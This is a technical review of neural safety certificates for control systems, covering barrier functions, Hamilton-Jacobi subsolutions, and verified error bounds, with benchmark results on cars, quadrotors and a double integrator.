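The method finds whole regions of counterexamples. It samples states across the state space, labels each by whether it breaks a condition, and trains an ensemble of decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating should cover a chosen share of all violations with high confidence. Training then draws states from these boxes and checks each state exactly before using it as a counterexample.

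This confidence is statistical, but it does not weaken the guarantee, because the trees only select the training data and the certificate must still pass the solver's check of the whole state space.

Clement and colleagues tuned both methods afresh and averaged the results over three random seeds. The times below cover the whole process.

| Task | Rate with gradient attack | Rate with enumeration | Time with gradient attack (seconds) | Time with enumeration (seconds) |
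|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |
| Racing car | none within 150 minutes | 61.6% | – | 1,729 |

The gain in size is clearest for the robot arm, whose rate rose by 21 percentage points. The spread between seeds was much smaller, at about 8 points for the gradient attack and 2 for enumeration. Uniform random sampling in place of the trees produced no certificate for the arm within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration produced one after about 2,100.

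On the cart-pole, the difference of less than one point is well within the spread of almost 5. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to the curved boundaries of the violating regions, which boxes fit badly. Enumeration still cut the total time by three quarters.

### A proof about a fitted model

The proofs apply to the functions given to the solver, which for most tasks include neural networks fitted to the original dynamics or constraints. When the dynamics are nonlinear, Yang and colleagues train a ReLU network to predict the next state and verify the certificate against that network. They also replace nonlinear constraints with fitted networks. Only the double integrator and lane keeping use their original formulas throughout. For the other seven tasks, the solver has proved that a fitted model never leaves the claimed set, or never violates a fitted constraint, or both.

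Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that it does not invalidate the benchmark, because one can treat the fitted model as the system under study. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms. They say that verification for a real robot would have to account for the model's error, and they leave this to future work.

Clement and colleagues make the assumption explicit. Their theorem says that a filter with a verified certificate keeps the system safe for ever, and it requires the fitted model of the system under the backup policy to equal the true dynamics at every state in the claimed set. They also suggest a way to relax this, which works as follows. Suppose the predicted next state f̂_π(x) is never more than η away from the true next state f_π(x), and W changes by at most K per unit of distance. Then

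W(f_π(x)) ≥ W(f̂_π(x)) − Kη.

If the solver proves that W(f̂_π(x)) ≥ Kη wherever W(x) ≥ 0, the true system cannot leave the claimed set either. Clement and colleagues did not apply this margin in their experiments.

The margin requires a proven bound η on the worst-case error. Training minimises the average squared error over samples, which doesn't provide that bound. The penalty used to make a dynamics network quicker to verify also makes the network less accurate if the penalty is set too high.

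The stricter condition also pushes the certificate away from the value function. Like V* in the braking example, the exact V^π has no slack, so it fails this condition at states where it is zero and the trajectory has yet to reach its lowest margin. In this respect, robustness to model error conflicts with closeness to the value function.

Both sets of proofs also hold only if the system stays in the box that the solver searched. The second condition requires W to be non-negative at the next state, but if that state lies outside the box, the solver has not checked what happens after it. Clement and colleagues rule this out by defining the dynamics as a map from the state space to itself.

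### A racing car with a verified filter

Clement and colleagues tested their filter on RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale autonomous car. The certificate uses four variables: the car's sideways distance from its path, its heading error, and the free room on its left and right. A planner and a standard path-following controller steer the car around obstacles. At each step the filter predicts the next state under the controller's steering command. If that state is in the claimed set, the filter allows the command. Otherwise a backup policy steers towards the middle of the free corridor.

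They ran five simulations with randomly placed obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds.

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Steps with intervention | Mean smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following controller alone | 5 of 5 | 0% | −0.07 m |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100% | −0.04 m |
| Controller with verified filter | 0 of 5 | 58% | 0.68 m |

The filter clearly helped, but the proof does not explain why. It shows that a car that starts in the claimed set and follows the backup policy never violates the constraint, provided the car's behavior matches the verified model. The backup policy alone crashed in four runs out of five, so in those runs the car either started outside the claimed set or did not match the model.

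The verified model assumes that the free room on each side of the car stays constant, but in these tests it shrinks whenever the car approaches an obstacle. A car that is safely inside the claimed set for a wide corridor can end up outside the set when the corridor narrows, even if it steers exactly as the model predicts.

Clement and colleagues also added a fallback that brakes the car when its predicted state falls outside the claimed set or it exceeds its operating limits. If the theorem's assumptions held, a car that started in the claimed set would never leave it and would not need this fallback. The verified model cannot brake because steering is its only control. The reported results do not separate the effect of braking from that of the certificate.

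Five independent runs without a collision are also too few to show that collisions are rare, since a true collision rate as high as 45% is still within the usual 95% confidence limit. The filter overrode the controller in 58% of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

Clement and colleagues then used the same certificate on the physical car, on a track that was new to it. The car completed a run past six obstacles without hitting any, which is useful evidence about the whole system, including its planner and brake.

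### Barrier functions make the same claim without a true value

Work on neural control barrier functions proves the same kind of result and has no true value function to live up to. A function B is a control barrier function if the constraint holds wherever B ≥ 0 and if, at each of those states, some admissible control satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the claimed set B is zero, so the control can keep it from falling. Further inside, B may fall, but only at a limited rate. A verifier has no reason to prefer a B that is close to V*.

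The split between training on an equation and verifying an inequality is older than Cersyve. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, trained a network towards the solution of

min{ℓ − B, max over u of dB/dt + γB} = 0,

with γ a positive constant. This is the infinite-horizon Hamilton-Jacobi equation with an added term γB, which lets the value fall gradually inside the safe set. The verifier, however, checked only that the claimed set satisfied the constraint and that the barrier inequality held.

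In their pendulum experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the verified network with Hamilton-Jacobi value functions computed on grids, testing the barrier inequality at a million states. A coarse grid solution failed at 1.9% of the states and a fine one at 0.0064%, or about 64 states. The verified network failed at none, but its claimed safe set was smaller than the fine grid's. Part of the difference comes from a small safety margin in the training loss, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy but shrinks the set.

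*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, November 2025) presents a faster verifier. It divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones). On each simplex, it computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics. If the resulting lower bound on dB/dt + α(B) is non-negative, the inequality holds on the whole simplex. If the bounds prove a violation, B is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

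This method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on two benchmarks, while dReal, the solver that Solanki and colleagues use, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method still took 2,147 seconds on the hardest benchmark and used about three million simplices.

Vertovec and colleagues leave the control free, so they prove control invariance, whereas Cersyve proves invariance under one policy. A filter must then find a suitable control at run time. Wang and colleagues, for instance, solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe control closest to the one requested.

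The methods also differ in how they treat nonlinear dynamics. Vertovec and colleagues approximate the given equations with linear functions and add a proven bound on the error. Their proof therefore covers the equations themselves, without assuming that a fitted network is exact.

Their guarantee is for continuous time, and Wang and colleagues point out that such a guarantee does not fully carry over to a digital controller, which updates its command only at intervals. Cersyve's discrete-time proofs avoid this problem but cover the constraint only at the time steps, not between them.

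All these methods accept or reject the claimed set as a whole. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) instead starts with a trained network that may be wrong in places and looks for a part of its claimed set that is provably invariant. The method first finds states where the discrete-time barrier inequality certainly holds, then searches among them for a complete connected piece of the claimed set, with B = 0 along its whole boundary.

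This is not quite enough in discrete time, because the system moves in jumps. It could leave the piece and land in another part of the claimed set where the constraint fails, without B being negative at any time step. Vaisi and colleagues therefore also check that B is negative everywhere else the system could reach in one step.

The method certified regions for a pendulum and for a three-variable bicycle model in under 20 seconds each. It works only for barrier networks with a single hidden layer, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The dynamics were again ReLU networks, each fitted to 2,000 samples, so the certified regions are invariant under these fitted dynamics.

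## Learning a function that can only understate safety

A barrier function can take any values as long as its claimed set is safe and invariant. In November 2026 Jang and Xiao set a stricter target by training a network towards a subsolution. A subsolution cannot overstate V* at states it marks safe, but it may understate V* by any amount, so it gives only one half of a value-error bound.

A robot that meets new obstacles has no time to retrain a network or run a verifier, so the goal is a single network that covers every arrangement of obstacles and errs by understating safety.

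### Two inequalities and a short proof

Let τ be the time remaining until the deadline. A differentiable function W(x, τ) is a subsolution if

- W(x, τ) ≤ ℓ(x) at every state and time, and
- H(x, ∇W) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W(x, τ) ≥ 0.

Here ∇W is the gradient of W with respect to the state, and H is again the best rate of change that the control can achieve. The minus sign appears because τ shrinks as time passes. Jang and Xiao call the left-hand side of the second inequality the residual, r_W.

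The greedy control, which picks the u that makes W rise fastest, keeps the system safe from any state where W is positive. Start at x with τ seconds left, and let ξ(s) be the state s seconds later. By the chain rule,

d/ds W(ξ(s), τ − s) = ∇W · f − ∂W/∂τ = H(ξ(s), ∇W) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0.

W therefore never drops below its starting value, and the first inequality gives

ℓ(ξ(s)) ≥ W(ξ(s), τ − s) ≥ W(x, τ) > 0

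until the deadline. So the state is truly safe. The greedy control achieves a worst margin of at least W(x, τ), which means that V* is at least W(x, τ) too.

The second inequality rules out the rippled function of the worked example, because it constrains the gradient.

States where W is zero need an extra condition. Suppose a point moves along a line at constant speed, with W = ℓ = −x². The claimed set is the single state x = 0, where the gradient is zero and both inequalities hold. But the point immediately leaves that state and violates the constraint. *A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Approach to Ellipsoidal Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Liu, Manzie and Dower, 2024) excludes such cases for the related problem of reaching a target. In the sign convention used here, it requires every state where W is zero to have states with positive W arbitrarily close to it. It also requires the velocities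 available to the controller to form a convex set.

This guarantee holds only over a finite horizon, which is one second for Jang and Xiao. If W does not depend on τ, the guarantee has no time limit and W is an invariance certificate.

### Polynomial subsolutions

Jang and Xiao credit the inner-approximation theorem to two earlier papers. In *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) instead prove that the true value is the only viscosity solution of its equation. A viscosity solution must be both a subsolution and a supersolution, and a function that is only one of these bounds the true value from one side. In *Inner-Approximating Reachable Sets for Polynomial Systems with Time-Varying Uncertainties*, Xue, Fränzle and Zhan (2018) state the inner-approximation theorem explicitly, with the opposite sign, and use it to compute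 safe sets.

Xue and colleagues look for a polynomial W that satisfies each required inequality on a ball containing the constraint set. They express the inequalities using sums of squares of polynomials, because a computer can prove that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it in that form. Finding the coefficients is then a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with efficient solvers. With signs converted, the program picks the valid polynomial with the highest average value, which favours a large claimed set.

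They also prove that valid polynomials of high enough degree come arbitrarily close to the true value, and that their claimed sets fill the interior of the true set. However, computing time rises steeply with the degree. For a seven-variable biological model on which a grid solver ran out of memory, the program took 57 seconds at degree 4, 73 seconds at degree 5 and 5,638 seconds at degree 6.

These systems have disturbances but no control. Adding a control makes the search harder because the set of valid functions is no longer convex. The average of two valid functions is also valid when W must not fall under any disturbance, but it can be invalid when only some control has to keep W from falling. Jang and Xiao give the example of a steered car. One function rises when the car turns left and another rises when it turns right, but their average does not change with heading, so neither turn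 raises it.

Korda, Henrion and Jones (2012), in *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems*, had already computed converging inner approximations for systems without control. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems*, extended this to systems with control. They compute an outer approximation of the region of attraction, extract a polynomial controller from it, and then compute an inner approximation for the system under that controller. Every step is convex, but the resulting set can only contain states in the region of attraction under the extracted controller.

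Jang and Xiao leave the control free. They replace the polynomial with a neural network and the sum-of-squares proof with a training penalty, so their method scales further but no longer proves that the inequalities hold.

### The largest subsolution

Jang and Xiao show that a function that only errs downwards can still come arbitrarily close to V* at any given truly safe state, because V* is the supremum of all subsolutions there. They describe this as a neural-setting version of a duality result that Richard Vinter published in 1993.

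The trajectory argument above proves the first half, that no subsolution exceeds V* on its claimed set. For the other half, we choose a safe state and a control signal whose worst margin from that state is within ε of the best possible. Let Φ be the worst margin that this signal produces from each state and time. Φ never exceeds ℓ or V*, and it cannot decrease while the system follows the signal, because less of the trajectory remains. Φ therefore satisfies both inequalities except at kinks, and smoothing it gives a subsolution within about ε of V* at the chosen state.

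In the braking example, the certificates p − c·v² are subsolutions that rise to V* as c falls to 1/2.

The result concerns which functions exist, but training may still produce a poor one. If a robot's top speed is v, the function ℓ − vτ is a subsolution that needs no training. It marks a state safe only if the robot could not reach an obstacle in the remaining time τ even by driving straight at it. In Jang and Xiao's car tests, a capped version of this function covered between 16% and 84% of the true safe set, depending on the obstacles.

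### Why solving the equation almost everywhere is unsafe

DeepReach trains on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as an equality. Jang and Xiao prove that even if the learned function W satisfied this equation at every state except a set of zero volume, such as a line in a plane, any error in W would overstate safety. If W has bounded slopes, equals ℓ at the deadline and satisfies min{ℓ − W, r_W} = 0 almost everywhere, then W ≥ V*. The proof assumes that there is no disturbance.

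For example, a vehicle drives forward into a funnel at 1 metre per second. It cannot slow down, but it can shift sideways at up to 1 metre per second. The tip of the funnel is y metres ahead, and the vehicle is x metres off the centre line. The margin is ℓ = y − 2|x|, which is positive inside the funnel. The vehicle will run out of room within y seconds, and on the centre line the true value with τ seconds left is y − τ.

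Now let W = ℓ. Off the centre line, steering towards the centre raises W by 2 per second and the forward motion lowers it by 1, so the residual is +1. Because ℓ − W is zero, the equation holds there. It fails only on the centre line, where steering cannot raise W and the forward motion lowers it by 1 per second. The centre line has zero area, so W satisfies the equation almost everywhere. Yet W marks the whole funnel safe for any length of time, and on the centre line it overstates V* by τ.

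The error is on a ridge in W. On each side of the ridge, the gradient points towards the centre, and the vehicle can follow it only as far as the ridge. Averaging the gradients from the two sides gives a sideways slope of zero and a residual of −1. When control is the only input, H is convex in the gradient, so averaging gradients can lower the residual but never raise it, which is why hidden errors at kinks are always optimistic.

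Fisac and colleagues note in their reach-avoid paper that, under their assumptions, the true value also satisfies its equation almost everywhere, so checking the equation almost everywhere is not enough alone to distinguish the true value from a false solution.

A one-sided condition alone does not remove the problem. In the funnel, W = ℓ also satisfies both subsolution inequalities wherever it has a gradient. The trajectory proof fails because it requires a gradient along the whole path, and the vehicle spends its time on the ridge, where W has no gradient.

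Networks with smooth activations, such as DeepReach's, cannot represent a kink, so they round off the ridge. The residual is then negative in a strip around the centre line, which can be so thin that random training samples rarely land in it. Jang and Xiao show that if W overstates V* by b and the first inequality holds, the violations along the greedy trajectory add up to at least b. They argue that a squared equality loss misses these violations because positive and negative residuals cancel, but squared residuals cannot cancel. If the strip is thin, an equality loss or an inequality loss can be small despite the violations. A better argument for their method is that it requires the residual to be positive by a margin and actively searches for violations.

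### How the network is built and trained

Jang and Xiao first cap the margin at a constant δ. This leaves the safe set unchanged and ensures that, at top speed v, an obstacle further away than vτ + δ cannot affect the capped value. The network's input therefore includes only the obstacles in a window around the robot. It consists of at most six disks, each described by its position relative to the robot, its distance and its radius. If the window holds more, the method merges pairs of disks into larger ones that cover them, which can only reduce the true value.

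The network has four outputs g₁ to g₄, which it turns into four candidate values:

W_i = ℓ_soft − τ · softplus(g_i).

Softplus is smooth and always positive, and ℓ_soft is a smooth approximation to the capped margin. W_i cannot exceed ℓ_soft regardless of training, so the first subsolution inequality holds, apart from smoothing error. The final value W is the largest of the four candidates.

Taking a maximum creates valley-shaped kinks where two candidates tie. These kinks are harmless because the controller can follow either candidate. Using the opposite sign convention, Liu and colleagues prove that the maximum of several smooth functions that satisfy the inequality is still valid in the viscosity sense.

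Training has to supply the second inequality. Leaving out some smoothing over the four candidates, the loss is

−average(W) + ρ · average(max(0, μ − r_W)²).

The first term pushes W up everywhere, which enlarges the claimed safe set. The second penalises residuals below a margin of μ = 0.02 and ignores those above it. Training raises the weight ρ when the share of violations exceeds a target of 0.1% and lowers it otherwise. This loss is used only in the second half of training. The first half uses the ordinary equality loss to bring W near V*.

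Since W depends only on the window, Jang and Xiao can search for violations among windows instead of whole scenes. Each search scans 4,096 random windows, adjusts them to make the violation worse, and keeps the worst 64 for further training. A network trained this way had a negative residual on 0.079% of two million new windows, compared with 0.216% without the search and 0.161% when trained on more random samples instead.

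Because of these violations, the theorem does not apply to the trained network, and Jang and Xiao do not claim that it does. They call the theorem "the target of our training" and leave formal verification of the inequality to future work. Verification would be hard because a window with six disks has 19 variables (two coordinates and a radius for each disk, plus the remaining time), while the largest system that Yang and colleagues verified has six.

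### Tests on a steered car

The first test system is a Dubins car, which moves at a constant speed and can only steer. It has three state variables, so Jang and Xiao could compute the true value on a grid. They compared their network with six other methods that handle changing obstacles:

- ORN-CBF and OCR are networks that read the robot's local observations.
- HJRNO and certFNO are neural operators, networks that map a whole obstacle field to a value function.
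- PCR+ExactBC takes the obstacles' positions and sizes as inputs.
- The template method computes a value for each obstacle separately and takes the lowest.

Recovery is the share of the true safe set that a method marks safe. A false-safe state is one that a method marks safe although its true value is below −0.02. The margin of 0.02 is the grid's error tolerance and a tenth of the cap δ = 0.2, so the false-safe count leaves out small errors at the boundary. To test for collisions, Jang and Xiao ran each method's own safety policy for one second from 2,000 states that the method marked safe, in each of up to eight scenes per setting. In nine settings, no window held more than six disks. The table shows four of these, but its last two columns cover all nine.

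| Method | Recovery, one disk | Four disks | Dead ends | Large scene | Highest collision rate | False-safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORN-CBF | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 2.7% | in every scene |
| OCR | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 1.1% | in every scene |
| HJRNO | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 14.6% | in every scene |
| Template | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 1.1% | in all six multi-disk settings |
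| PCR+ExactBC | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.6% | in all six multi-disk settings |
| certFNO | 0.904 | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.593 | 1.2% | in two settings |
| Jang and Xiao | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.980 | 0 | none |

Jang and Xiao's network was the only one with no false-safe states and no collisions. Its recovery was slightly lower than most of the others', partly because recovery, like the true feasible rate, does not penalise false-safe claims. After a statistical correction that held all the methods to the same safety standard, its recovery was the highest or tied for the highest in every setting.

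Even with exact single-obstacle values, the template method marked unsafe states safe. It recovered the entire safe set in all nine settings, but its policy collided in 1.3% of runs in the dead-end scenes. The lowest of the separate values can exceed the true value because the car may be able to avoid each disk separately but not all of them with one manoeuvre.

Jang and Xiao's clearest test of the one-sided loss was to train the same network design with the equality loss throughout. That network missed 0.69% of the safe set, compared with 0.89% for the one-sided loss, but it produced false-safe states and collided in up to 0.14% of runs. The one-sided loss does not guarantee safety, however. Of the 18 networks they trained with it, 17 had no false-safe states or collisions in these tests, but one with a different architecture collided in 1.98% of runs.

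Jang and Xiao also trained DeepReach separately for each of eight scenes. With at least ten minutes of training per scene, it had no false-safe states, but its policy collided in up to 0.7% of runs. They attribute the collisions to the optimism of equality training. That may be only part of the explanation, because the policy derived from the grid solution also collided in 0.09% of runs. A method that classifies states as safe right up to the true boundary has no margin for errors from the grid or time steps.

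Jang and Xiao's final network failed only in three further settings where it had to merge disks. In one cluttered scene, it marked 784 unsafe grid points as safe, about one in 100,000. All of these points involved merged disks larger than any in the training range, which a run-time check can flag. In the setting with eight disks, the policy collided twice in 48,000 runs. Both runs started from truly safe states that the claimed set correctly included, so the greedy control caused the collisions.

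### Tests on a quadrotor

The second system is a quadrotor with ten state variables that flies among spheres between a floor and a ceiling, again with a one-second horizon. No grid solution is available, so Jang and Xiao tried 1,027 fixed control sequences from each state and counted the state as safe if any of them avoided every obstacle. This reference set leaves out safe states that need some other manoeuvre, so a state outside it that a method labels safe may still be safe. They therefore could not count false-safe states as in the car tests, and instead used collisions under each method's own policy as the measure.

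| Method | Recovery, sparse | Collisions | Recovery, dense | Collisions | Recovery, large room | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR+ExactBC | 0.998 | 0.05% | 0.990 | 0.60% | 0.978 | 0.18% |
| DeepReach, trained per scene | 1.000 | 0.10% | 0.997 | 0.29% | 0.998 | 13.2% |
| Jang and Xiao | 0.995 | 0.004% | 0.793 | 0.16% | 0.964 | 0.025% |

Jang and Xiao's network had the fewest collisions in all three settings. Its recovery fell to 0.793 among dense obstacles, where merging produced spheres outside the training range in 59% of windows. The risk of collision was also higher than average near obstacles. In a larger set of scenes, the network's policy collided in 0.3% to 0.5% of runs that started within half a metre of a sphere, compared with 1.1% to 2.0% for PCR+ExactBC.

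When the target violation rate for this system was lowered from 0.1% to 0.01%, the share of claimed states with a negative residual fell from 0.1% to between 0.003% and 0.007%, and collisions became 2.5 to 15 times rarer. This supports using the inequality as a training target, since a network that comes closer to satisfying it is safer in practice.

DeepReach's result in the large room resembles the rippled function in the braking example. The set it marked safe was nearly right, with all but 0.7% of its states in the reference set. But DeepReach's own policy crashed from 13% of the states it marked safe, because the gradient of its value function gave the wrong controls. Jang and Xiao had used the same training budget as in the small rooms, although the large room has 8.6 times the area.

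## Certified distance to the true value: the CARe method

Jang and Xiao's trained network still violates the subsolution inequality at a small share of states, and it may understate the true value by any amount. Solanki and colleagues' method, CARe, solves both problems for very small systems with a deadline T. A solver certifies a bound on the network's error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at every point of a chosen domain, and a comparison argument converts it into a bound on the network's distance from the true value V*.

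They believe CARe is the first method to give such guarantees for learned reachable sets in continuous time. Grid solutions usually lack a proven error bound too, because it is hard to predict how fine the grid needs to be.

### What the solver checks

Let W be the trained network and X the region of states to be covered. The solver tries to prove two statements:

- Boundary error: |W(T, x) − ℓ(x)| ≤ ε₁ for every x in X.
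- Residual: |D_tW + min{0, H(x, D_xW)}| ≤ ε₂ for every x in X and every time t from the start t₀ to the deadline T.

DeepReach's training loss measures the same two errors, but only at sampled points. To cover the points in between, Solanki and colleagues write the network out as a formula, differentiate it symbolically and have dReal search for a point where either statement fails. They split each absolute value into two searches, one for errors that are too high and one for errors that are too low, and run all the searches in parallel. They stop the rest as soon as one finds a counterexample.

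No algorithm can decide every nonlinear formula of this kind, so dReal works with a small tolerance δ. A counterexample it reports may be spurious, since the point may exceed the limit only when the tolerance is applied. If dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the result holds exactly. The tolerance can therefore cause unnecessary retraining but not a false certificate.

A large error in one region raises ε₂ for the whole domain, even if the average error is small. Solanki and colleagues therefore add the largest error in each training batch to the loss. This term has a weight of 10% while training proceeds backwards from the deadline and 30% during the final fine-tuning. After finding a counterexample, they fine-tune the network again and draw 10% of the samples from the area around it.

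### From the residual to the value error

If both statements hold, then

|W(t, x) − V*(t, x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

The proof lowers W by the right-hand side to get a function that cannot exceed V*, and raises W by the same amount to get one that cannot fall below it. It assumes that the trajectories involved stay in X. The lowered function is

W⁻ = W − ε₁ − ε₂(T − t).

The amount subtracted shrinks at the rate ε₂ as the deadline approaches, so D_tW⁻ is larger than D_tW by ε₂. The gradient across states does not change. Since the residual of W is at least −ε₂,

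D_tW⁻ + min{0, H(x, D_xW⁻)} ≥ 0, with W⁻(T, x) ≤ ℓ(x).

The minimum is never positive, so D_tW⁻ is never negative. At a fixed state, W⁻ therefore never exceeds its value at the deadline, so W⁻(t, x) ≤ ℓ(x) at all times. The minimum is also never larger than H, so D_tW⁻ + H ≥ 0. The inequalities W⁻ ≤ ℓ and D_tW⁻ + H ≥ 0 define a subsolution, so the trajectory argument for subsolutions gives V* ≥ W⁻.

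The raised function is

W⁺ = W + ε₁ + ε₂(T − t),

and it satisfies the reverse inequalities:

D_tW⁺ + min{0, H(x, D_xW⁺)} ≤ 0, with W⁺(T, x) ≥ ℓ(x).

No control can achieve a worst margin above W⁺. To see why, take any control and imagine a copy of the system that follows the same path but sometimes pauses. Where H is negative, the copy moves, and W⁺ changes at a rate of at most D_tW⁺ + H ≤ 0. Where H is zero or positive, the copy pauses while time continues, and W⁺ changes at the rate D_tW⁺ ≤ 0.

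W⁺ therefore never rises along the copy's path. At the deadline T, the margin at the copy's state is at most the value of W⁺ there, which is at most the starting value W⁺(t, x). The real system never pauses, so it passed through that state at or before the deadline. Its worst margin is therefore at most W⁺(t, x), which gives V* ≤ W⁺. A standard comparison theorem for viscosity solutions covers cases where the copy would have to switch between moving and pausing infinitely fast.

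If ε₁ is 0.01, ε₂ is 0.2 and two seconds remain, the bound is 0.41. With half a second left, it is 0.11.

Solanki and colleagues derive the same bound from two auxiliary value functions, which are supposed to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with ε₂ added or subtracted. The preprint's formulas for these functions do not match those equations. For a system that never moves, for example, the formula for the upper function gives ℓ(x), but its equation has the solution ℓ(x) + ε₂(T − t). The error does not affect the stated bound, which follows from the modified equations' actual solutions, V* + ε₂(T − t) and V* − ε₂(T − t).

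### The bound comes with a controller

A value-error bound alone does not give a safe control, as the rippled function in the braking example showed. CARe proves more than such a bound because the residual contains the derivatives of W.

W⁻ and W have the same gradient with respect to the state, so they give the same greedy control. From any state where W⁻(t, x) ≥ 0, W⁻ never decreases under that control, and the margin stays at or above W⁻(t, x) until the deadline. States where W⁻ is exactly zero need no extra condition, because the inequality holds throughout the domain, not only on the safe side. The argument also works with a disturbance, because the greedy control maximises the worst-case rate of change of W⁻ and any other disturbance can only raise that rate.

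W⁻ is therefore a time-varying invariance certificate. If the system is in the set {W⁻ ≥ 0} at time t, the greedy control keeps it in this time-varying set until T. A filter can use the greedy control as its backup policy without a separate proof.

The greedy control is also close to optimal. W is at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) below V*, and W⁻ is lower than W by the same amount, so the greedy control's worst margin is within 2(ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)) of the optimum. In the example with two seconds left, this gap is at most 0.82.

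CARe gives no useful certificate for the rippled function. The function's residual reaches about 4 in the box used for the braking example, so the bound over 8 seconds would be at least 32 metres.

Safety requires only the bound V* ≥ W⁻, and its proof uses two of the solver's four searches, the ones for an upper limit on W(T, x) − ℓ(x) and a lower limit on the residual. A designer who wants a conservative filter but does not need to know how conservative it is can skip the other two.

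Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, proves a similar pair of results for controllers that bring a system to rest at the lowest total cost. If the residual at every state is at most a fraction ε of the running cost there, the learned value is within the same fraction of the true value. The controller derived from the learned value then exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε), which is 22% for ε = 0.1. A one-sided bound on the residual is enough to prove that the controller brings the system to rest.

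Like *ConDR* (2026), Jang and Xiao train a network to be a subsolution from the start. CARe instead turns an ordinary approximation into a subsolution by lowering it. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) also encloses the true solution between a subsolution and a supersolution, but for ordinary differential equations. It verifies the enclosure with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers to account for rounding errors.

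### Trajectories that leave the domain

The solver checks W only inside X, but the system may leave X before the deadline. The bound can then fail even if both errors are zero.

Suppose a car without brakes rolls at 1 metre per second towards a wall at position 2. The margin is ℓ = 2 − x, and the solver checks positions 0 to 1. Let W depend only on the car's position at the deadline. W is 2 minus that position if the position is at most 1, and levels off smoothly at 0.9 for positions beyond 1.

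W equals ℓ at the deadline everywhere in X, and it satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation exactly because the position the car will reach at the deadline stays the same as it rolls. So ε₁ and ε₂ are zero. But from position 0 with three seconds left, W is 0.9, while the true value is 2 − 3 = −1. The car leaves the checked stretch of road after one second and hits the wall after two.

The lower half of the bound holds only if the greedy trajectory stays in X until the deadline, and the upper half only if an optimal trajectory does. If the system's speed through the state space never exceeds M, both conditions hold for every state further than M(T − t) from the edge of X. For long horizons, few or no states in X may be that far from the edge.

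Liu's less wasteful method for total-cost problems also applies to safety. If W⁻ is negative everywhere on the edge of X until the deadline, a greedy trajectory that starts with W⁻ ≥ 0 cannot reach the edge, because W⁻ would have to fall first. The solver can also check this condition. The method works when the safe region lies well inside the domain, as with a pole that must stay nearly upright, but fails when the unsafe region is an obstacle in the middle and the safe region extends to the edge.

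The theorem in the CARe paper concerns a system on the whole state space, but the solver covers only X. The paper plots its test case on a square from −1 to 1 in position and velocity. A system at position 0.9, moving outwards at 0.9, leaves that square within about an eighth of a second, whatever its controller does. If the solver checked only this square, the proof does not cover states like this one.

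The Hamilton-Jacobi equation used here also assumes that the dynamics do not change with time, although Solanki and colleagues' set-up allows them to. Suppose a current carries a drifting boat away from a rock at 1 metre per second for one second, then back towards it at the same speed for another. The boat ends where it began, so its worst margin is its starting distance. The equation gives a value 1 metre lower, because taking the minimum with zero discards the metre gained on the way out but keeps the metre lost on the way back. The upper half of the bound therefore fails here, but the lower half still holds because it follows the real trajectory. This failure makes a filter too cautious, but not unsafe.

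### After the deadline

Like any finite-horizon guarantee, the certificate ends at T, and it cannot always be renewed. Suppose a filter has a certificate for the next five seconds and lets the driver steer for a tenth of a second. The system may then be in a state where the network certifies only the remaining 4.9 seconds and W⁻ is negative for a new five-second horizon. The filter can still apply the greedy control under the original certificate, but the guarantee ends at the original deadline. A longer horizon weakens the bound because the term ε₂(T − t) grows in proportion to the time remaining, and an infinite horizon leaves no finite bound.

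### The double-integrator experiment

Solanki and colleagues tested CARe on the double integrator, the system of the braking example. They computed a forward reachable set, which consists of the states that the system can reach within one second from a disk around the origin. The function at the start is

x₁² + x₂² − R²,

where x₁ is position and x₂ is velocity. It is negative inside the disk. States where the lowered network W⁻ is positive are certainly out of reach, and the rest form an outer approximation of the reachable set.

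The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons with sine activations, preceded by a layer that supplied powers of the inputs, such as t² and x₁². Because the horizon was one second, the total bound ε was ε₁ + ε₂, with 95% of it allotted to the residual. The target dropped by 10% after each success.

| Round | Target ε | Training (seconds) | Verification (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
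| 1 | 0.300 | 837 | 1,367 | certified |
| 2 | 0.270 | – | 22 | counterexample |
| 3 | 0.270 | 181 | 2,735 | certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | – | 5,537 | certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | – | 237 | counterexample |

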